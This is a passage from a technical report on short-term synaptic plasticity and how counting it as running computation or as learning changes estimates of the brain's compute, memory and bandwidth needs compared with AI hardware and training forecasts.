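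Researchers have replicated behavioural-timescale plasticity many times, but according to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, its biological mechanism is still unclear. One candidate for part of the trace is CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active for a while after calcium switches it on. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found a severe deficit in this form of plasticity in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling.

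### Whether the fading change starts the lasting one

Short-term potentiation often comes before long-term strengthening, for at least three possible reasons. The fading change might trigger the lasting one. The same calcium might start both changes, which would then develop in parallel. Or the fading change might make neurons more likely to fire together again, as in the bursts between words in Fiebig and Lansner's model, and this repeated firing might produce the lasting change.

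The best argument that fast changes turn into lasting ones is continuity. Kasai cites many studies in which short-term potentiation passed smoothly into long-term potentiation, and short-term swelling of spines into lasting enlargement. However, a fading short-term change and a growing long-term one can also add up to a smooth curve when neither causes the other.

Several results suggest that long-term strengthening doesn't require the short-term stage. Some slow stimulation methods produce long-term strengthening with hardly any short-term potentiation before it. Kasai also describes mice that lack GluA1, a component of some receptors on the receiving side of the synapse. Their short-term potentiation is weaker, but their long-term strengthening is almost normal. These mice do badly on tests of spatial working memory but normally on tests of lasting spatial memory. This fits the idea that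 the fading change serves working memory and the lasting change can arise without it, although lacking GluA1 could affect behaviour in other ways too.

Shin, Parra-Bueno and Yasuda (2025), in *Formation of long-term memory without short-term memory revealed by CaMKII inhibition*, found a similar separation within a single task. When they inhibited CaMKII in mice learning to avoid something unpleasant, the mice's memory was impaired after one hour but not after one day. The inhibition also affected the strengthening of synapses from the cortex to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, more at one hour than at one day. Shin told Lab Online, in *An alternative pathway for long-term memory formation*, that there must be a parallel route to long-term memory that bypasses short-term memory.

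This is strong evidence that not every lasting memory must first pass through the one-hour stage. It is weaker evidence about the role of changes that fade in seconds or minutes, because such a change could have occurred and faded normally before the first test and still helped to start the lasting memory. CaMKII's role also seems to differ between kinds of plasticity, since the mutation that Xiao and colleagues studied disrupted a lasting change in the hippocampus. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they affected the enzyme in different ways and measured different things.

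To separate the three possibilities, an experiment would have to alter the fading change without altering what triggered it. The pressure mechanism offers a way to do this. If researchers could stop a terminal from responding to pressure while its spine swelled as usual, the calcium signal in the spine would be intact but the short-term rise in release would be missing. If the synapse still became stronger for hours, the rise in release would merely accompany the lasting change. If it didn't, they would need to repeat the experiment while making the two neurons fire in the pattern they would normally have produced. If that restored the lasting change, the rise in release would have mattered because it promoted further firing.

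The opposite experiment would be easier, because Kasai's laboratory has already increased release by pressing on terminals without any joint activity. If that increase always disappeared within half an hour and no lasting change followed, the temporary increase would not be enough to start a lasting one.

In behavioural-timescale plasticity, a fading signal called the eligibility trace almost certainly starts the lasting change, but its identity is unknown. Augmentation and slow facilitation last for about the right time, but no experiment described here connects them with the trace. Researchers could test for a connection by removing synaptotagmin 7 from the input cells, checking that this abolishes facilitation and augmentation at those synapses, and then causing a plateau two seconds after an input. If the input still strengthened, the trace would have to be something else, and a model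 that updated only u and x would not reproduce this kind of learning.

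## What each choice does to the compute estimate

A program that follows the Tsodyks-Markram equations needs roughly 30 FLOPs each time a spike reaches a synapse. For the whole brain, that comes to between 3e14 and 3e16 FLOP/s, compared with 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s for a model that only adds a constant weight. These figures, and any below without a cited source, are this report's own calculations from the equations, not published estimates.

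The compute count is the same whether we classify short-term plasticity as running computation or as learning. The classification matters when someone multiplies one part of the estimate, leaves a part out, or compares the result with an AI system.

### The cost of one spike

The program doesn't have to store u and x themselves. It is cheaper to store how far each has moved from rest: g, the amount by which u exceeds U, and s, the missing fraction of the transmitter supply. When a spike arrives, the program does the following (the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one):

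| Step | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last spike | Δt = t − t_last | 1 |
| Fading factors | E_F = e^(−Δt/τ_F) and E_D = e^(−Δt/τ_D) | 22 |
| Facilitation | g ← (1 − U)(U + g·E_F), then u = U + g | 4 |
| Supply | s ← s·E_D, then x = 1 − s | 2 |
| Release | r = u·x, then s ← s + r | 2 |
| Effect on the receiving neuron | Add A·r to its voltage | 2 |
| Total | | 33 |

The program calculates fixed quantities such as 1 − U and 1/τ_F in advance, so they add no operations per spike. For a rested synapse with U = 0.2, the facilitation step gives g = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and u = 0.36, as in the earlier worked example.

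The two exponentials account for 20 of the 33 FLOPs. The figure of ten operations for each comes from Eugene Izhikevich, who in 2004 compared how many operations several neuron models require. Carlsmith relies on those comparisons but says he hasn't verified them. Izhikevich wrote "only ten operations", so the true number may be higher on some machines.

It may also be much lower. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 values, would be precise enough for a simple synapse. At that precision, a program could look up each fading factor in a short list of stored values instead of calculating it, which would leave about 13 FLOPs. If all the synapses of one axon have the same τ_F and τ_D, the program could also work out the first two rows of the table once for the whole axon, and each synapse would need only the remaining 10 FLOPs.

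More realistic equations need more compute. Hennig's correction for faster refilling adds a third variable and about 17 FLOPs, though the supply equation still has an exact solution. A separate variable for augmentation adds about 14 more, which brings the total to 64. A synapse that only depresses needs about 18. So 30 is a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

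Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's task performance. At 33 FLOPs per spike, transmission and short-term plasticity together stay below that level only if synapses receive fewer than about 3e13 spikes per second in total, which is near the bottom of his range. His guess could still be right, because a well-designed system might not need to copy the brain's synapses. But his middle estimate for learning, 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike, looks too small to cover these equations unless the program uses shortcuts.

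### Updating at spikes or at every millisecond

A program that updates every synapse once per millisecond needs far more compute than an event-based one. The simplest update moves u a small step towards U by calculating u + (U − u)·Δt/τ_F, then does the same for x. Each variable takes three operations, so each step takes six per synapse. With 1,000 steps per second and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the total is 6e17 to 6e18 FLOP/s, or 200 to 2,000 times the event-based figure. Storing g and s instead would cut each step to two multiplications, but the total would still be 2e17 to 2e18 FLOP/s.

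Almost all of this work happens at synapses that aren't receiving a spike, and the program can skip it. Because the equations have an exact solution between spikes, one multiplication after a second without spikes gives the same answer as 1,000 multiplications, one per millisecond. The stored values go out of date between spikes, but they don't affect the receiving neuron until the next spike.

The time-step method uses 6,000 FLOPs per synapse per second at any firing rate. The event-based method uses more than the time-step method only when a synapse receives more than about 180 spikes per second, or about 60 if the time-step program stores g and s. A few cortical inputs reach such rates, but the average is probably no more than one spike per second.

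Programmers who simulate spiking neural networks (SNNs) already use this shortcut for long-term plasticity. *Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics* (Bautembach, Oikonomidis and Argyros, 2021) describes a simulator that doesn't update a synapse until its sending neuron fires. Together with faster tracking of which neurons had fired, this made synapse updates 30 times faster than updating every synapse at every step. Delaying updates until the sending neuron fires also works for facilitation, but the speedup doesn't transfer directly because the simulated synapses followed spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

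The method can fail in several ways:

- **The equations may have no exact solution.** Suppose recovery depends on calcium binding to proteins that fill up, so that the rate of recovery keeps changing in a complicated way. The program may then have to take small steps. Bautembach and colleagues let such a synapse wait for the next spike and then replay all the steps it missed. This greatly reduces traffic to and from memory, but the number of calculations stays the same.
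- **Something else may change the synapse during the silence.** Glia or transmitter from a neighbouring cell could do this, as could a chemical messenger that lowers U. If these influences are occasional, the program can treat each one as another event. If they vary continuously, it needs either a formula for their combined effect or regular updates.
- **The cells may not use spikes.** The eye's light-sensitive cells release transmitter in a graded way, and some neurons have direct electrical connections. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, point out that such interactions can greatly increase the minimum amount of work.

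How much inactive connections reduce compute also depends on the hardware. Many chips for artificial networks carry out multiplications by zero like any others, so inactive connections reduce their work very little. Carlsmith considers this an engineering problem, since some newer designs skip these multiplications.

Neurons themselves are harder to leave alone, because a neuron's voltage keeps changing and it may fire at any moment. Some large simulations therefore update neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrive. Brette and colleagues give the cost of one simulated second as

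c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt is the length of a time step, F is the average firing rate and p is the number of synapses per neuron. c_U is the compute needed to update a neuron once, and c_P is the compute needed to deliver one spike to one synapse. Including short-term plasticity raises c_P from 1 to about 33.

The effect on the total depends on how much compute the neurons take. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 1.3e15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. At the low end of the range for spikes, adding short-term plasticity raises the combined total from about 1.3e15 to 1.6e15 FLOP/s, an increase of about a quarter. At the high end, it raises the total from 2.3e15 to 3.4e16 FLOP/s, a factor of 15. Whether short-term plasticity counts as running computation or learning therefore matters less if neurons fire very rarely.

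### When synapses can share their state

Simulators often avoid storing separate variables for every synapse. Each input to a neuron can open channels that close over several milliseconds. If the resulting currents all fade at the same rate, a program can track only their sum and get the same result. Brette and colleagues explain that this works only if the equations are linear and each spike adds an amount that doesn't depend on the synapse's state. Facilitation and depression don't meet the second condition, because the jump in u depends on u, and the release depends on both u and x.

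Synapses can also share computation at the sending end, because all the synapses of one axon receive the same spikes. If they also have the same U, τ_F and τ_D, and the model describes only average release, then u and x are identical at all of them, and the program can update one pair of values for the whole axon. Each synapse then needs only two FLOPs, to multiply the release by its own A and add the result to the receiving neuron's voltage.

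For the whole brain, the shared updates would take 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s, which is negligible beside the 2e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s for the synapses. Short-term plasticity would therefore only double the compute of the one-FLOP model, whereas separate updates would multiply it by 33. The saving would remain if an axon's synapses fell into, say, ten classes with different constants. Ten shared updates take 310 FLOPs, which is less than one FLOP per synapse for an axon with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses.

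Real synapses may vary too much for this. Pyramidal cells have depressing synapses onto some cells and facilitating ones onto others, which the ten classes could handle. But when Soldado-Magraner and colleagues compared synapses of the same class, those from the same neuron behaved hardly more alike than those from different neurons. If the brain uses these differences, as they propose, each synapse needs its own u and x. If the differences are mostly accidental, a model could probably use an average for each class.

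Random release also limits how much state synapses on the same axon can share. A synapse that has just released its only vesicle is in a different state from a neighbour that failed to release, even if their constants are equal. The two could still share u, which in the model depends only on spike times, but each would need its own x. Rosenbaum and colleagues' work on random release suggests that this difference would sometimes affect the signal.

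An associative change can't be stored as one value shared by all of an axon's synapses, because that would erase the difference between the face neuron's synapses onto the right name and the wrong one. Parts of the calculation can still be shared. In Fiebig and Lansner's rule, the averages p_i and p_j belong to single neurons, so the program needs only one of each per neuron, but p_ij belongs to a pair. If a logarithm takes as many FLOPs as an exponential, converting these averages into a weight alone takes 13 FLOPs at each synapse.

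The program must also account for spikes in the receiving neuron. In Bautembach and colleagues' method, it keeps a record of each neuron's recent spikes, typically covering 64 time steps, so it doesn't have to update all of a neuron's incoming synapses whenever that neuron fires. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program reads the receiving neuron's record and processes any spikes since the last arrival. If both neurons fire equally often, it processes on average one of the receiving neuron's spikes for each arriving spike, which roughly doubles the compute per arriving spike.

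### Adding, doubling and leaving out

When an estimate is a plain sum, classifying short-term plasticity as computation or as learning doesn't change the total. Suppose transmission takes 1 FLOP per spike and short-term plasticity takes 10, which is close to the figure for synapses that share their fading factors. If long-term learning follows a simple Hebbian rule that takes 4, the total is 15 FLOPs per spike, whether the 10 is counted under computation or learning.

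But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted described learning as a multiplier. If learning doubles the cost of a network, the total depends on what goes into the network before the doubling:

| Treatment of short-term plasticity | Calculation | FLOPs per spike | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running computation, and learning doubles all of it | (1 + 10) × 2 | 22 | 2.2e14 to 2.2e16 |
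| A separate entry, and learning doubles only transmission | 1 × 2 + 10 | 12 | 1.2e14 to 1.2e16 |
| Learning, on the assumption that the doubling covers it | 1 × 2 | 2 | 2e13 to 2e15 |
| Running computation, with learning left out | 1 + 10 | 11 | 1.1e14 to 1.1e16 |
| Learning, with learning left out | 1 | 1 | 1e13 to 1e15 |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 11, although both are supposed to include transmission, short-term plasticity and learning. The third is wrong if the model needs short-term plasticity, because the doubling covers only changes to lasting weights. Counting short-term plasticity as learning and then using this multiplier accidentally leaves it out.

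The choice between 22 and 12 is harder, because it depends on whether the brain's learning has to trace a weight's later effects through u and x, as Diaz and Hesse's successful rule did. A full backward pass through those variables would take about as much compute as the forward calculation, which gives 22. A rule that adjusts each lasting weight without tracing those effects would give a figure closer to 12. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about firing rates.

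A modeller could also count short-term plasticity twice. Marblestone suggested 10 to 100 FLOPs for transmission partly because a synapse's response depends on recent spikes. A modeller who takes 10 FLOPs from that range and then adds another 10 for short-term plasticity under learning gets 20 for work that requires about 11. This error is less serious than the omission because it only nearly doubles the total, but doubling the total again for learning would bring it to 40.

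### Comparisons with AI systems

The last two rows of the table matter most for comparing a brain with a trained AI system. Someone who wants to know how much compute it takes to run each may leave out learning on both sides. At 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, the middle of the range, the brain then needs 1e14 FLOP/s if short-term plasticity counts as learning, or 1.1e15 FLOP/s if it counts as running computation.

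One of Carlsmith's reference points is the V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 in 2020. Matching the compute of a running brain would take one V100 if short-term plasticity counts as learning, and eleven if it counts as running computation.

As described earlier, the one-FLOP comparison counts the AI system's use of recent input but may leave out the brain's. If facilitated synapses hold some of the brain's working memory, the one-FLOP model represents a brain that can recognise a digit but may forget a phone number during a two-second pause.

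An AI system may not need facilitation to remember a phone number. Networks with fixed weights learned Kozachkov and colleagues' memory task, and Carlsmith asks only how much compute would be enough. This is a good reason not to treat 11 FLOPs per spike as a minimum, but a weaker reason to use 1, because a network that holds its memory in continued firing needs compute for that firing. Removing facilitation from a brain model justifies a lower estimate only if tests show that the model can still do the task.

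Whether short-term plasticity counts as running or learning matters less in an estimate of lifetime compute, because the brain does both throughout life and there is no reason to leave out either. About 1e9 seconds pass in 32 years, so a brain that needs 1e15 FLOP/s uses about 1e24 FLOP by that age. With 1e14 spikes per second and the second row's 12 FLOPs per spike, the total is 1.2e24 FLOP under either classification. Accidentally omitting short-term plasticity, as in the third row, would reduce the total to 2e23 FLOP.

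Training estimates are more sensitive to this choice. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, drew on his analysis to study when it might become feasible to train different kinds of AI systems. Training a network involves running it many times, so a network that takes more compute to run generally takes more compute to train. If training took the equivalent of 1e10 seconds of running (an invented figure), a system that runs at 1e14 FLOP/s would need 1e24 FLOP to train, and one that runs at 1.1e15 FLOP/s would need 1.1e25 FLOP.

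People making this kind of estimate leave out the compute the brain uses for learning, because they calculate training compute separately. Anything they class as learning is therefore missing from the estimate of running compute, and from every repetition of that figure in the training estimate. Classing short-term plasticity as learning, at 10 FLOPs per spike, lowers the training estimate by a factor of 11. That is about three and a half doublings of the compute developers can afford. If that compute keeps doubling, the difference is enough to move a forecast by several years, unless the doublings are very fast.

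Training could take still more compute if each synapse has more constants to adjust. The variables u and x aren't trained, but U, τ_F and τ_D might be, along with A, which would give each synapse four trained constants instead of one. Larger models often need more training data, so in the worst case the amount of data might rise too. But Natschläger and colleagues' network performed well with fewer constants than an earlier design, so networks with more capable synapses may need fewer constants in total.

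None of this shows that a future AI system will resemble the brain closely enough for these numbers to apply. Carlsmith points out that whether the system is brain-like doesn't matter for predicting when AI will reach human-level performance.

### Higher estimates

Some estimates are so high that short-term plasticity hardly affects them. For example, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), a researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, argued for about 1,000 FLOPs (or the equivalent) per synapse per second. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quoted this argument, but their own guess was about 1.

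Davidad imagines that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting variables, which change about 100 times per second in importantly nonlinear ways. This gives 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 1e17 FLOP/s for a brain with 1e14 synapses. Since a synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, this amounts to 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike. The Tsodyks-Markram update, by comparison, takes 3 to 33 FLOPs per synapse per second.

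He adds that his estimate would be a lot lower for inference alone, without learning and memory. People often dismiss processes inside the cell as too slow to affect the brain's immediate response, but he argues that this doesn't make them unimportant for learning. Moving short-term plasticity between running computation and learning would change the estimate for either by at most 33 FLOPs out of a total of 1,000. But short-term plasticity could still make up most of the estimate for running computation, if everything else that runs quickly needs only one addition per spike.

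Davidad's argument depends on whether the variables he has in mind need regular updates. He mentions the complex timing of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, but precise timing alone doesn't require regular updates, since Bautembach and colleagues simulate a rule of that kind by updating synapses only when their sending neurons fire. That method probably wouldn't work for ten variables that influence one another nonlinearly, because the program would have to step through the time between spikes to calculate their values. Davidad's brief argument doesn't show that a brain model must include such variables to perform well. He also acknowledges that it isn't fully independent of Carlsmith's estimate, because the two had discussed the subject earlier.

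Time-step counting also explains much of the gap in some older estimates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain at the level of spiking neurons would need 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that the method they used elsewhere in the same table would give 1e19 FLOP/s, by multiplying 1e15 entities by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps per second. If the simulation used those 10 FLOPs only when a spike arrived, and each entity received one spike per second, the total would be 1e16 FLOP/s.

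Detailed models of single neurons can require far more compute. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2e21 FLOP/s, more than 60,000 times the highest event-based figure for short-term plasticity, 3e16 FLOP/s. He doesn't regard this as strong evidence that the brain's computation requires that much, partly because a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well.

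### Memory and data traffic

Much of the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concerns memory rather than arithmetic. One commenter, who works on AI hardware, calculated that the brain's synaptic weights would take up 68 terabytes at one byte each, and argued that memory would be a tighter limit than the number of operations. The author replied that counting synapses probably overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because several synapses may act as one connection and a single piece of information may need many copies.

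Short-term plasticity makes the commenter's problem worse. Storing u and x for each synapse, at one byte each, raises the 68 terabytes to 204. For the usual range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the total rises from 100–1,000 terabytes to 300–3,000. Storing separate values of U, τ_F and τ_D for each synapse, also at one byte each, would double the total. The time of the last spike adds almost nothing, because the program can store it once per axon.

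Bautembach and colleagues tested their simulator on V100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Holding 300 terabytes would take 18,750 of these chips, whereas four would be enough for the arithmetic at the low end of the range. On these chips, then, the two extra variables increase the hardware needed mainly because the program has to store them.

Short-term plasticity also increases the amount of data the program has to move. If the program works only when spikes arrive, it reads the weight and both reads and writes u and x, moving five bytes per spike. For the whole brain, that would be 50 to 5,000 terabytes per second, compared with 10 to 1,000 for constant weights. The chips that hold the data could handle this, at about 0.7 terabytes per second each, if the program reads memory in an orderly way.

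Updating every synapse each millisecond would need 400,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth even at the low end, about 30 times what those 18,750 chips could deliver. Bautembach and colleagues calculate that a much smaller network, with a billion synapses, 40% of them plastic, and 10,000 updates per second, would need 96 terabytes per second to run in real time.

A program can trade some of this memory for extra arithmetic. The values of u and x depend only on an axon's recent spikes and the synapse's constants, so a program could store the spike times once per axon and recalculate both values when needed. Replaying the last ten spikes would take roughly ten times as many FLOPs. Izhikevich made a more extreme trade in a large brain simulation. According to Carlsmith, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the anatomy at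 every time step.

The program could also save memory by deleting g and s at any synapse that has been silent for ten seconds and treating them as zero. With a time constant of 1.5 seconds, only about 0.1% of a facilitation trace remains by then. If most neurons hardly ever fire, as some recordings suggest, this could free much of the extra memory. It would work less well for augmentation, which takes longer to fade.

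Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, treat arithmetic and memory traffic as separate measures of a brain model's computational demands. In their example, simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of one human brain hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, took about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. That is about 16 minutes, or more than 90 times slower than real time, for a network with far fewer synapses than the 1e14 or more in a human brain.
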